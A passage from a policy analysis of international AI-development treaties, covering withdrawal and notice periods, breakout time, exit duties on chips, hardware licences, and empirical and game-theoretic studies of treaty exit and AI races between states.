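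Four months is the longest notice period this argument allows. If intelligence agencies took a month to notice the construction, the period could last only three months. Finke adds that his figure assumes members can neither prevent nor predict an outsider's growth in computing power, and that good monitoring of chips might change this. Four months is also fairly short by historical standards, at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements whose notice periods Koremenos and Nau analysed.

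Scher and colleagues first consider the remaining members, who need time to inspect the departing state and take its chips out of use. Their draft also lets a threatened member take protective actions, such as sabotage, against an outsider instead of racing it, which makes a long notice period workable.

If unrestricted AI development doubles the length of task AI can do every four months, a year's notice covers three doublings, enough to go from tasks that take a person one week to tasks that take eight. Four months' notice covers only one doubling. A longer notice period protects the remaining members by delaying when the departing state can pursue this progress freely. But if a member is leaving to respond to an outsider, the delay lets the outsider make that progress first. An escape clause would ease this conflict, because a threatened member would no longer need a quick exit and the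 notice period could be long enough to protect everyone else.

Finke would leave out a withdrawal clause if no outside state had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI. He cites the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty and the controversial withdrawals from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The naval treaty is a weak example because it let any party end it from 1936, and Japan used that right. It better supports a fixed period without early exit, which is roughly what a five-year agreement without a withdrawal clause would be.

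The condition could also stop holding after signature. If training efficiency tripled every year, a state that could reach only a twentieth of the cap in 2028 could match the best system permitted that year about 2.7 years later. Members that had given up the right to leave would then have to rely on changing the cap together.

### How long would breakout take?

Breakout time for AI is the time a state needs to gain the forbidden capability. It does not end when the state exceeds the cap, which may take only days. The American government could estimate Iran's nuclear breakout time from its centrifuges and uranium because physicists know how much material a bomb needs. Nobody knows how much computation a superintelligent system would need, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how far today's frontier is from such a system. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and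 Scher, 2025) lists among its open research questions how long a state would need to make its own chips, build a data centre or reach a given level of capability.

Suppose the imaginary treaty of 2028, with its cap of 10^27 FLOP, was meant to prevent a system that needed 10^30 FLOP with 2028 methods. If efficiency triples every year, the same system will need about 4.1 × 10^27 FLOP in 2033. Suppose also that the departing state has a cluster that performs 10^26 FLOP a day.

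| What the state has in 2033 | Time to the forbidden system |
|---|---|
| A finished copy of such a system, hidden since before the treaty | Almost none |
| The cluster and 2033 methods | 41 days |
| 2033 methods and chips, but no data centre | About 5 months, if it builds as fast as anyone has |
| 2033 methods, but no chips and no chip industry | Perhaps a decade or more |
| The cluster, but only 2028 methods | 27 years |

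The decade is Scher and colleagues' estimate for a world that had decommissioned its AI chips and the industry that makes them. The other figures count only construction and computing time and leave out the failed experiments any real project would have. Even so, the second and last rows show how much five years of better methods could help a state with the same chips.

The estimate of a decade also explains the surrender duty. Scher and colleagues let members keep their chips so that people can go on using existing AI systems. They accept that this makes breakout faster and rely on inspections to make the risk tolerable. A state that leaves is no longer inspected, so they want it to have a long breakout time before it goes.

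Breakout also gets faster as chips accumulate. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. Both stop improving their AI systems, but their computing power doubles every six months. If the follower secretly resumed development on the first day of the pause, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. If it waited one year, it would need 8.6 months, and if it waited two years, 5.7, although the visible gap between the countries would be the same. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months even at the start. Gan presents these figures as an illustration, not an estimate.

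A fixed notice period therefore gives less protection as the pause continues. Suppose the follower withdraws openly and keeps to the limits until its notice expires, while the leader stays paused. By Gan's figures, if the follower gives six months' notice on the first day, the leader has about 16 months before the follower catches up. If the follower gives notice a year later, the leader has about 13 months, or nearly 18 if the notice period is twelve months. Drafters who expect chip stocks to keep growing could make the notice period lengthen over time, though this would worsen the problem with outsiders that Finke describes.

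### What can a departing state give back?

Exit duties reach some of the assets that shorten breakout much better than others:

- Chips are the easiest to deal with, because inspectors can count them, ship them abroad or watch somebody destroy them. But the surrender rule covers only clusters larger than 16 H100 chips. If one unmonitored cluster of that size needs two years to reach the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP, a government that connected a thousand of them efficiently after leaving would reach it in under 18 hours. Inspectors would have to find these small clusters too before they could honestly certify that the state was harmless.
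- Chipmaking machines matter more in the long run. If Anyone Builds It's *Article VI*, part of an annotated treaty on the companion site to a 2025 book on superintelligence, notes that AI chips typically last only a few years, while a factory can supply new ones for many. It is particularly concerned about a country that joins and then builds up its chip industry. The exit duty covers the machines, though not the engineers who know how to run them.
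- Stored models take up very little space, and a state can copy them before it deletes them in front of inspectors. The draft requires certification that the state cannot deploy dangerous AI but has no separate deletion procedure. Scher and colleagues want to stop training before anyone has a model that can substantially automate AI research, because controls on training alone would no longer be enough. If a state had hidden such a model, surrendering its large clusters would give much less protection.
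- Staff cannot be handed over, and the withdrawal article does not mention them.
- Insight into better training methods stays in people's heads and on their disks. No exit duty can remove it, so the draft restricts the research from the start.

After a state leaves, the remaining members could still offer its AI researchers visas and jobs, and there are few enough researchers to make this practical. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the leading AI companies at around 5,000 and say the group critical to frontier development probably numbers in the hundreds. While the state is a member, inspectors can interview researchers and check where they work. In 1994, governments set up the International Science and Technology Center to keep former Soviet weapons scientists employed on peaceful projects, and the draft cites it as a precedent for monitoring researchers and offering them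 incentives. A departing government could stop its researchers from leaving, but the offer would cost the others little.

The remaining members can also stop sharing new insights. In Gan's calibration, the follower initially gets 81 percent of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. Halving the speed at which ideas spread lengthens the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, while halving the growth of its research capacity, a stand-in for limits on hardware, lengthens it only to 13.3. Hardware still matters, because removing all of a state's chips is a far more severe measure than slowing their growth. But members should probably cut a departing state off from unpublished research on the day it gives notice, when the duty to surrender chips has barely begun.

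The timing of the duties also has a legal purpose. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that withdraws no longer has to perform the treaty unless the treaty provides otherwise. Scher and colleagues place the surrender within the notice period, when the state is still a member and refusing would be a violation. Once it has left, the main sanction is the threat of protective actions, which rests on the draft's contested view of self-defence.

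The custody rule has a gap if the departing state is the United States or China. Each can block the Executive Council's decisions, and the withdrawal article does not suspend a departing member's vote, so either could reject every proposed custodian for its own chips. In *Article XV*, the version on the If Anyone Builds It site, an international agency called the ISIA approves the custody instead. That would avoid a direct American or Chinese veto if the agency could act without their consent.

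### Off-switches, licences and chips abroad

Scher and colleagues mention stronger devices that their draft leaves out. All are meant to make surrender automatic, so that the other states do not depend on the departing state's cooperation.

With mutual off-switches, American and Chinese officials would install a mechanism in the monitored clusters that let either country permanently shut down the other's. A shutdown would be fast and would need no inspectors when a country left. But the same chips might run the other country's banks and hospitals, and a government could not undo a shutdown based on a false report. In an unrelated crisis, each side might fear losing its chips first. A government planning to leave would also have a strong reason to look for a way around the switch before giving notice.

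Hardware licences are a gentler option. Manufacturers would build locks into all new AI chips, which would stop working unless several parties kept approving them. If a state left, the others could stop renewing its licences. In the example above, the forbidden system takes 41 days to train, so a 30-day licence that nobody renews would stop the run about three-quarters of the way through. A cluster twice as fast would finish within 21 days, before the licence expired. Shorter licences are therefore safer, but they need renewing more often, and each renewal lets one government threaten another's AI industry in disputes over tariffs or Taiwan.

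Licences would not cover older chips, which would become a smaller share of the total as companies bought new ones. But Scher and colleagues argue, in explaining why inspectors must find existing chips, that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share. They also think some stronger devices would need only "a little technological investment", but elsewhere they doubt that the security of current AI chips could withstand a determined state.

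That weakness could hurt the side that keeps its promises. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares agreements in which chips enforce the rules themselves with agreements that only verify compliance. If one state had secretly learned to bypass the locks, the others might take longer to catch up than under a verification agreement, because they would first have to unlock their own chips, and the cheat would gain a larger lead. The paper concludes that agreements based on verification would probably be more stable, provided they could address the danger while the verification worked. By the same reasoning, a licence regime might need an agreed way to release the remaining members' chips if one state broke the rules.

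Moving data centres to third countries avoids relying on electronics, because the host could confiscate or destroy a withdrawing member's chips. But the host would then have the chips, which would give it a short breakout time of its own. The host would need enough electricity for both powers' computing and enough independence to resist pressure from either. A powerful government might also try to seize the site before leaving the agreement.

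Finke assumes that members do not hold keys to one another's chips. In his scenario, states comply mainly because a violation would damage their reputation, so nobody could force a departing state to hand anything over. This may help explain why he proposes no exit duties.

### Would a departing state comply?

One objection to strict exit terms is that a government willing to give up its chips, its chip industry and any chance of building advanced AI has little reason to leave, while one that leaves to build advanced AI will keep its chips. Scher and colleagues largely concede the second point, noting that the consequences of leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty "did not prove sufficient" to stop North Korea's nuclear programme. One of the draft's authors has also acknowledged having little confidence in the specific withdrawal terms because of a lack of expertise, and expects governments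 to negotiate them heavily.

One proposal is to make leaving unattractive. Members could run existing AI systems on their own chips, while outsiders would face export controls and possibly sabotage. This would probably deter a middle-sized country that buys its chips from abroad. It would be much less likely to deter the United States or China, which have nuclear weapons and large AI industries of their own. A strike on an American data centre would risk a war, so the threat is weakest against the two states whose exit would matter most.

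The earlier signing example on exit rights makes the limit clearer. Each of two states had a 10 percent chance of finding the agreement intolerable. A state that then left lost 3, and the other state lost *L*. Now let *X* be the departing state's loss, including any exit duties. Signing is then worth 1.6 − 0.1(*X* + *L*) to each state.

| Exit terms | *X* | *L* | Value of signing |
|---|---|---|---|
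| No duties | 3 | 15 | −0.2 |
| Duties that the departing state fulfils | 8 | 5 | 0.3 |
| Duties that it refuses, accepting sanctions | 6 | 15 | −0.5 |

Neither state signs without exit duties, because *L* is above the earlier limit of 13. Duties that protect the remaining state make signing worthwhile, even though each state knows it may have to fulfil them. But if a departing state would lose only 6 in total by refusing, it will refuse duties that bring its loss to 8. The agreement is then worth less than one with no duties, because the departing state suffers sanctions and the other gets no protection. The duties can therefore be no heavier than the punishment the remaining members are able and willing to impose.

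Exit terms would be useful even against a government that refuses to follow them, if they revealed the refusal early. Scher and colleagues' draft gives a departing state twelve months to give up its chips but sets no intermediate deadlines, so the state could appear to cooperate for eleven months without giving up any, then refuse. A schedule might require a full inventory within two weeks, half of the large clusters under seal by the end of the third month and the rest by the end of the sixth. A state that missed the three-month deadline would give the others nine months' warning that it did not intend to comply.

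Advance warning of withdrawal matters because a treaty may be more likely to break down openly than through secret cheating. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) recommends Plan A, in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence until 2040. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* argues that the deal breaking down is a larger and more underrated risk than a covert project. Inspections designed to find hidden data centres do little about a government that openly withdraws and keeps its known ones.

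## Do flexible agreements attract more members, and do they last?

Finke, Miotti, and Scher and colleagues would all let a state leave an AI agreement. The usual argument is that more states will join if they know they can get out. Formal models and studies of single treaties support this argument. Researchers comparing hundreds or thousands of agreements have also found some evidence that flexible terms attract members, mostly in trade and environmental agreements. There is very little evidence on whether agreements with flexible terms last longer.

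### Most treaties have a way out

In *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, Koremenos (2016) found withdrawal provisions in 70 percent of the 234 agreements she sampled and escape clauses in 19 percent. Only 13 had no withdrawal provision, escape clause or end date. End dates were most common in economic agreements, appearing in over 80 percent of them, compared with just over half of environmental agreements.

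Security agreements are less likely than human rights agreements to have an exit clause. In *Exit, No Exit*, Koremenos and Nau (2010) studied a random sample of 142 treaties and found that 60 percent had one. Helfer reports in *Flexibility in International Agreements* that almost all the human rights agreements in the sample had an exit clause, but more than half of the security agreements did not. The clauses most often require twelve or six months' notice, and the large majority let a state leave without giving a reason. Most treaties in the sample have only two parties, and Helfer suspects that exit clauses are more common in treaties with many.

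Koremenos and Nau also found longer notice periods where states had more to gain by cheating. Koremenos's 2005 test linked end dates to uncertainty. But in 2014 Mark Copelovitch and Tonya Putnam found that earlier cooperation between the same states also affects how they design a new agreement. Two governments with a long record of treaties together may want fewer safeguards than two with no such record, even if they face the same uncertainty. Researchers who ignore that record could mistake the effect of trust for an effect of uncertainty.

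### Do flexible terms bring in members?

The clearest evidence that flexibility attracts members comes from trade. In 2008 Jeffrey Kucik and Eric Reinhardt studied anti-dumping duties, which WTO rules allow against imports sold at unfairly low prices. A government needs a domestic procedure to impose these duties, so only some countries can use this flexibility. They found that countries with such a procedure were more likely to join the WTO, accepted tighter limits on their tariffs, and charged lower tariffs in practice.

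A government that already planned to open its markets might adopt an anti-dumping procedure first, which would produce the same pattern. Kucik and Reinhardt used a statistical model to correct for this, but the correction depends on the model's assumptions. Anti-dumping duties are also easier to use than the official escape clause, so a clause with demanding conditions might attract fewer members.

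The evidence from environmental agreements is more mixed. Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger (2020), in *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences*, used data on 619 agreements to study which ones states chose to sign between 2004 and 2014. They controlled for factors including each agreement's subject, popularity and enforcement rules. The odds below come from their two main models.

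| Notice required to withdraw | Share of agreements | Odds that a state signs, relative to 12 months' notice |
|---|---|---|
| More than 12 months | About 2% | 7.6 to 10.7 times as high |
| Exactly 12 months | About 34% | The same |
| Less than 12 months | Just over 25% | About 0.15 times as high |
| No notice period stated | About 36% | 0.45 to 0.57 times as high |

Agreements with short notice periods did worst. Those that stated no notice period, some of which may not allow withdrawal at all, did better, but not as well as those with twelve months' notice. This would make sense if governments want the right to leave but also want protection against others leaving suddenly.

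The estimate for long notice periods is fragile. It rests on only about a dozen agreements, 2 percent of the 619. When Peacock and colleagues ran the same model on 1994 to 2004, long notice was associated with fewer signatures instead of more. The estimate is therefore a poor basis for negotiators to choose a notice period.

In the same models, states were more likely to sign agreements with internal flexibility, such as the right to make reservations or exceptions. Each step on a flexibility scale from 0 to 3 roughly doubled the odds of signing. Provisions for punishing violators with sanctions or revocation lowered the odds by about 85 percent. States may have found flexible agreements safer, or they may have signed the ones that required little of them. Familiarity with the notice period also raised the odds. A state that had signed four agreements with the same notice period had about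 twice the odds of signing another as a state that had signed one.

Indirect evidence also suggests that some states ask for exit rights as a condition of joining. In *Insuring the weak*, Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans studied international organisations founded between 1945 and 2014. Exit clauses were more common in those that decide by majority or weighted voting than in those that require unanimity. They argue that states that can be outvoted want protection against later decisions. When governments created the International Seabed Authority, for example, developing countries feared that weighted voting would favour rich ones. The founders adopted majority voting and included an exit clause.

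In the paper's model, an exit clause can protect a weak member even if nobody uses it. Suppose the member gains 3 from an organisation and would get 0 outside it. If it can leave freely, it will go once the majority's policies take more than 3 from it, so the majority stops there and the member stays. Without the clause, the majority could take more. Daßler and colleagues warn against concluding that a clause has no effect just because no state has invoked it. Their regression shows that exit clauses are associated with voting rules, but not how many states would have stayed out without the clause.

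### How often states leave

States rarely leave treaties unilaterally. For *Damaged Relations*, Schmidt collected 2,579 treaties with three or more parties from the UN's register for 1945 to 2010. States ratified them 74,255 times. In only 572 cases, one state left while the others stayed bound, or about once for every 130 ratifications. In 222 of these cases, no state had left the treaty before.

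| Subject of treaty | Treaties | First departures | First departures per 100 treaties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 244 | 9 | 3.7 |
| Environment | 454 | 39 | 8.6 |
| Economics | 1,049 | 121 | 11.5 |
| Human rights | 396 | 77 | 19.4 |

Human rights treaties nearly always have an exit clause and lose members most often, while security treaties often lack one and lose members least often. This pattern doesn't show that exit clauses cause exits, because these treaties differ in many other ways. Some treaties also belong to more than one category. The register doesn't record states that stop complying without giving notice, which is one way to abandon a security treaty, and Schmidt's data leave out two-party agreements such as the ABM Treaty.

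In investment treaties between two countries, national policy seems to matter as much as the wording of the clause. Huikuri and Shim count 176 unilateral terminations of such treaties between 1995 and 2021. India ended 75, Ecuador 25 and Indonesia 21, together more than two-thirds of the total.

In a 2019 study of withdrawals from international organisations, Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas found that democracies leave more often than other states, and that one state's exit makes other exits more likely. The second finding is a worry for agreements that depend on a few large members. However, it is hard to tell whether states are copying each other or responding to the same events. The five neighbours of Russia that left the landmine ban, for example, all cited the same threat.

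### What happens to a state that leaves

Schmidt mainly asks whether other governments become less willing to make agreements with a state that has left a treaty. He compares the treaty's remaining members with states that never belonged to it. He looks at treaties the departing state has already joined and counts how many each group ratifies per year.

Schmidt illustrates the method with seven states. Before one of them leaves a treaty, the two other members each join the departing state in 1.5 treaties on average, and four outsiders each join it in 1. Afterwards both averages are 0.5, a fall of 1 for the members and 0.5 for the outsiders, so he attributes the members' extra fall of 0.5 to the exit. This inference is valid only if the two groups' averages would otherwise have changed by the same amount. To make that more plausible, he matched each member with outsiders that had a similar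 history of cooperation, trade and power.

Over the seven years from a state's exit, the remaining members ratified 7.9 percent fewer agreements with it than comparable outsiders did. For an average treaty with about 25 members, this means roughly 339 ratifications instead of 368. The outsiders' behaviour did not change. Schmidt therefore thinks exit damages a state's relations with the partners it left behind, and doubts that it gives the state a bad reputation with everybody.

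The effect was larger when a major power left and when the treaty had at least 20 members. After exits from economic and security treaties, the remaining members also signed fewer agreements on other subjects with the state that left. The data include only nine security exits, so that result comes almost entirely from economic treaties.

Schmidt studied France's 1966 withdrawal from the NATO agreement on the status of allied forces. President Johnson ordered officials to avoid reprisals, but senior American and West German officials still pressed France for greater concessions in the talks that followed. The Soviet Union said it would be happy to sign an alliance with France. NATO members joined fewer agreements with France until President de Gaulle's death in 1970, but by 1972 their cooperation had returned to its earlier level. In Schmidt's full sample, however, cooperation was still below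 its earlier level ten years after an exit.

The method counts a minor technical agreement the same as an alliance, and the sample includes departures that hardly anyone would resent, which probably makes the average effect smaller. Members may also differ from outsiders in ways that the matching missed. Even so, this is the best available evidence that a state loses something by leaving an agreement lawfully, even when no treaty specifies the loss. The loss is modest, about one agreement in thirteen, and would be unlikely to deter a government that expected a lasting military advantage from leaving.

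### Why flexible agreements can look worse than they are

None of these studies compares agreements that differ only in whether they have a clause, because governments choose the terms to suit the problem. The invented figures below show how a simple comparison can mislead. Suppose that an exit clause raises an agreement's chance of lasting twenty years by 10 percentage points, whether the problem is easy or hard. Suppose also that governments put the clause in 80 of 100 agreements on hard problems, but in only 20 of 100 agreements on easy ones.

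| | Easy problems | Hard problems | All agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an exit clause | 18 of 20 last | 40 of 80 last | 58% last |
| Without an exit clause | 64 of 80 last | 8 of 20 last | 72% last |

Exit clauses lengthen the life of agreements for both kinds of problem, although a researcher who saw only the last column would conclude the opposite.

Agreements that nobody signed distort the comparison further. In the earlier example of two states deciding whether to sign, neither would accept an agreement without an exit clause. Unsigned agreements don't appear in treaty registers, so they are never counted as failures. If the 20 hard agreements without a clause in the table had never been signed, the share of agreements without a clause that last would rise from 72 to 80 percent. The clause would then look even more harmful, even though it made hard agreements possible.

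Strict terms can look worse than they are for a similar reason. Huikuri and Shim coded the exit clauses of 2,536 investment treaties and found that when the country sending the investment was a democracy, treaties with less democratic partners had longer commitment periods. They argue that democracies want to bind governments they do not trust to protect investors. If the treaties with longer commitments ended in disputes more often, the cause might be the partner rather than the strict clause.

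Researchers can reduce these problems by modelling the choice to join, as Kucik and Reinhardt did, or by comparing the same states before and after an exit, as Schmidt did. But neither method can account for treaties that governments never signed. Huikuri and Shim note that flexible exit clauses do not necessarily make exits more likely, but they explain why clauses differ and do not test whether treaties with easier exits last longer.

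### Few results on weapons or new technology

Very little of this evidence concerns security. The nine departures in Schmidt's data are too few to analyse separately, so he turned to the French case. Some of the environmental agreements that Peacock and colleagues studied cover weapons, but these were not clearly more or less likely to attract signatures than agreements on pollution. Koremenos and Nau found that most security agreements in their sample lack an exit clause, but this does not show what effect such a clause has.

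Averages for security treaties may also be a poor guide to arms limits. Most of these datasets group alliances with missile caps, although a secret violation is much more dangerous under a cap. Koremenos found that 63 percent of disarmament agreements formally involve an intergovernmental organisation in monitoring, compared with less than a quarter of other security agreements.

None of these studies measures how quickly the technology covered by an agreement was changing, so drafters still have to rely on case histories, such as those of the Washington Naval Treaty and the ABM Treaty.

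## What would different AI surprises do to an agreement?

No study has examined how a technical shock affects a limit on AI, because no such limit exists. The best substitute is to work out how particular surprises would affect the imaginary treaty with its cap of 10^27 FLOP. The rigid version of the treaty has no end date and no exit, and only a unanimous vote can change the cap. Negotiators could add an end date after five years with a lapse rule, updates by a technical body every two years, an escape clause reviewed by a panel, or a right to leave on twelve months' notice.

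| Surprise | Rigid text | End date | Scheduled update | Reviewed escape | Exit right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One member secretly finds a much better method | Harms: the finder pulls ahead lawfully | Harms if it is near | Helps if tests reveal the jump | Does nothing | Harms: the rival may leave on suspicion |
| A non-member catches up | Harms: members must stand still | Does nothing unless it is near | Helps: members raise the cap together | Helps if one member is more exposed | Helps, but may start a wider race |
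| An incident reveals more danger | Harms if the cap is too high | Does little | Helps most | Does nothing, or harms | Does little |
| Research reveals less danger | Harms: the cap outlives its purpose | Helps, but ends the whole cap | Helps most | Fits badly | Helps as a threat, harms if used |

### An incident, good news and an outsider

The incident is the easiest case. Suppose a system trained under the cap breaks into hospital networks in several countries, and most governments conclude that the cap is too high. The technical body can lower the cap at the next update, or immediately if it has emergency powers. Under the rigid text, one doubtful member could block the change. An end date adds little, because frightened governments would probably renew the cap. An escape clause only permits larger runs, so it could be harmful if a government claimed to need a bigger system to defend its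 hospitals.

Good news is harder to act on. If researchers showed that they could control much larger systems than the cap allows, raising the cap might help the country that is already ahead, and Finke cites an estimate that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Beijing might therefore dispute the evidence, and under the rigid text it could keep the cap in place alone. The end date would remove that veto, but also the cap. An update within a range agreed in advance would be better. A member could also threaten to leave unless the others raised the cap, but leaving would destroy the agreement over a change that the others might have accepted later.

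If a non-member catches up, the rigid text binds only the states that accepted limits. Updates let the members raise the cap together, and an escape clause is useful if the outsider mainly threatens one member. An exit right with short notice, like the four months Finke proposes, would free both powers to respond, but also to race each other. They may not need to respond so early. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that if rivals are only moderately hostile, or the lagging rival is not very capable, the lagging rival will not use a risky technology unless it catches up.

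### A breakthrough that only one member knows about

The hardest case begins without a violation. Suppose a laboratory in one member state finds a training method that achieves the same results with a tenth of the computation. A training run at the cap would then achieve what previously took 10^28 FLOP.

A tenfold gain would be large compared with the present gap. If effective computation grows twelvefold a year, the uncapped pace assumed earlier, a seven-month American lead is a factor of about 4.3. A Chinese laboratory with the tenfold method would move from behind to about 2.3 times ahead, and an American one would extend its lead to a factor of 43. Estimates of the lead also depend on models that outsiders can test, so unreleased systems could make the true gap larger or smaller.

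The finder has a reason to stay silent, because the technical body would probably lower the cap if the finder reported the method. In the compute-cap game with a discount factor of 0.7, lasting mutual compliance is worth 10 to each state. Suppose the secret method adds 1 a year to the finder's payoff, and the agreement collapses to 1 a year for each state if the rival learns of it. The finder then does better by staying silent as long as the chance of discovery is below about 21 percent a year. If the method adds 2 a year, that threshold rises to about 43 percent.

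If one party secretly finds a better way to train AI systems, an escape clause with a well-chosen penalty does not help, because the finder never needs to use it. The rival could try to invoke the clause, but would have to prove to a panel the existence of a method it had never seen. Scheduled tests are more useful, since a sudden improvement in systems trained with the same amount of computation would be suspicious. The finder could still submit an ordinary model for testing and withhold the better one. If an end date were near, the finder could refuse to renew.

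The rival may also react to a breakthrough that never happened. Suppose staying in the agreement is worth 10 to the rival if the other side has no secret method and 0 if it has one, while leaving to race is worth *R* either way. The rival leaves if it thinks the chance of a secret method is above 1 − *R*/10.

| What the rival expects from a race | *R* | Suspicion at which it leaves |
|---|---|---|
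| Disaster for everyone | 0 | Never |
| A long race that nobody clearly wins | 3.3 | 67% |
| A good chance of a decisive lead | 8 | 20% |

Suppose the rival first sees a 10 percent chance that a secret method exists, and then a model trained under the cap does surprisingly well on a test. If such a score is four times as likely with a secret method as without one, Bayes' rule raises that chance to about 31 percent. A government that expects a decisive lead would now leave the agreement, even though the odds are better than two to one that there is no secret method.

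Governments have made similar mistakes. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, describe how the United States reacted when the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 about Soviet missile production. The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and might have hundreds of missiles by 1959. In 1961 the United States, which had 40 intercontinental missiles, learned that the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000.

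An exit right would let a party lawfully leave because of a mistaken belief, but an agreement without one would probably not stop it from leaving. A right to demand tests of the other side's newest models before giving notice of withdrawal would do more to prevent such a mistake, provided the tests also covered internal models.

### Does it help to know what the rival has?

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two competing companies and think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Each company chooses how fast to develop AI, while safety research advances at a fixed speed. Once the more capable company gets ahead of safety research, both face a risk of a disaster that ends all their profits. Each company's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's.

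If the risk is low, only racing is stable. If it is high, the two sides can keep pace with safety research, and always racing is no longer stable. In between, both outcomes are possible. Fudenberg and Koh then let each side hide its progress for a fixed time. In the middle range, the two sides can sustain restraint only if that time is short, because a side that races in secret keeps its lead after the other finds out.

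With the profit figures from one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples and a constant risk of 0.7 in the model's units, restraint survives a delay of up to about 0.2. If the risk is 0.9, it survives a delay of up to about 0.6. Restraint fails at any delay when the risk is below 0.5, and survives any delay when the risk is 1 or more. The units do not translate into months, but restraint can survive longer secrecy when the technology is more dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay.

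Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, had reached a nearly opposite conclusion. In their model, each team has a random level of capability and decides how much safety to give up for speed. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the chance that it avoids a disaster. Enmity measures how bad a rival's success would be, from 0 (no worse than one's own) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). Their formulas give these risks of disaster for two teams when capability matters twice as much as cutting corners:

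| What the teams know | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 19% |
| Both teams' capability | 42% | 23% |

Teams that learn they are almost level cut corners to get ahead. A third team makes this worse, raising the 42 percent to 53 percent, so the treaty's members have a reason to avoid turning an outsider's progress into a three-way race.

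Emery-Xu and colleagues changed one assumption, allowing a less capable state to win by luck. In their model, a race in which states know each other's capability is more dangerous than a secret one only if a small lead nearly settles the outcome. Otherwise it is safer, because states that discover they are far apart in capability compete less. In one of their examples, knowledge becomes more dangerous than secrecy once a performance lead of 0.1, on a scale where capability runs from 0 to 1.44, gives about a 65 percent chance of winning.

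These results can be reconciled because the models differ. Armstrong and colleagues and Emery-Xu and colleagues study a race in which each side chooses its safety level once and cannot make its restraint depend on the other's. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, competitors keep watching and responding to each other, as treaty members would. Disclosure should therefore help while a cap is in force, but if the cap collapses, news that the rivals are almost level could make the race more reckless.

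### A race or a problem of trust?

A surprise tempts a government to leave an agreement only if the government thinks it would benefit from racing. The preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) analyses this choice for two states that each decide once whether to race or pause. Two of its seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. A state that races gains speed but accepts a 15 percent chance of losing control of the resulting superintelligence, which would harm both states. A state that pauses may still be the first to develop superintelligence, and would do so safely.

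A safe win is worth 1 in the model, and a rival's safe win is worth 0 if the winner takes everything. *C* is how bad a loss of control would be on the same scale. The table uses the paper's formulas and its lower setting for technological uncertainty. In the last column, one state would have a 73 percent chance of winning if both made the same choice.

| Cost of losing control (*C*) | States are level | One state is ahead |
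|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race |
| 2 | Both race or both pause | Both race |
| 5 | Both race or both pause | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

The same breakthrough can therefore have opposite effects. If both governments put the cost at 2, they can sustain a pause while they are level. Once one moves ahead, the government behind does better by racing even if the leader pauses, and the leader then races too. If both put the cost at 5, the leader prefers to pause whatever its rival does, and the rival does best by pausing too.

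An incident that raised the expected harm from losing control from 1 to 2 would turn a certain race between level rivals into a problem of trust. Learning that the danger was exaggerated could do the reverse. If research lowered the estimated danger of racing from 15 to 5 percent, level rivals could sustain a pause only if they put the harm from losing control at about 2.9 or more, instead of 1.6. If they put it at 2, the pause would fail, although both would still be better off if it held. Steadily learning to manage the danger can have a different effect. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety research favours restraint, because the two sides can then keep advancing without getting ahead of it.

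Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly fear a loss of control. They cite the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023 and President Biden's executive order on AI safety that year. But President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and statements of concern do not show how a government would weigh a disaster against a decisive lead. The paper also assumes that both states assign the same cost. A treaty between a government that puts it at 1 and another that puts it at 5 would be much less stable than either might expect.

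*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which coming second is so unattractive that both sides deploy early, however large the catastrophe would be. If my rival will certainly deploy a system with a 15 percent chance of disaster, and I would face the same 15 percent by deploying first, the size of the disaster makes no difference to my choice. It matters only if my restraint lowers the chance of disaster, as it does in Roussel and colleagues' model. Much of the disagreement about racing is over whether one country's restraint would have that effect.

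*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race, and that its benefits may be smaller than supporters assume. The opposing view is common in Washington. Roussel and colleagues report that when campaigners called for a ban on superintelligence in 2025, James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, warned that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

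If both governments believe that a race would end badly, leaving is not tempting in itself. They still face a problem of assurance, in which each would restrain itself if it were confident that the other would too. Some company leaders describe their own position this way. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused, and he answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei agreed but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

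In a second model, two companies that share a fear of disaster may still race until it happens. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that advance until each decides to stop for good, and each fears that the other may be a type that never stops. If trust is low, both race until disaster strikes. With moderate trust, they may stop at once or race to the end, and with high trust, an endless race between two rational companies becomes very unlikely. Faster detection can at first make stopping unstable, because each company would rather wait until it sees the other stop, but stopping becomes stable again once detection is fast enough. By analogy, slightly better inspections might encourage each government to wait for the other to stop first, so a treaty should require both to stop on the same day.

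### Rigid terms or flexible ones?

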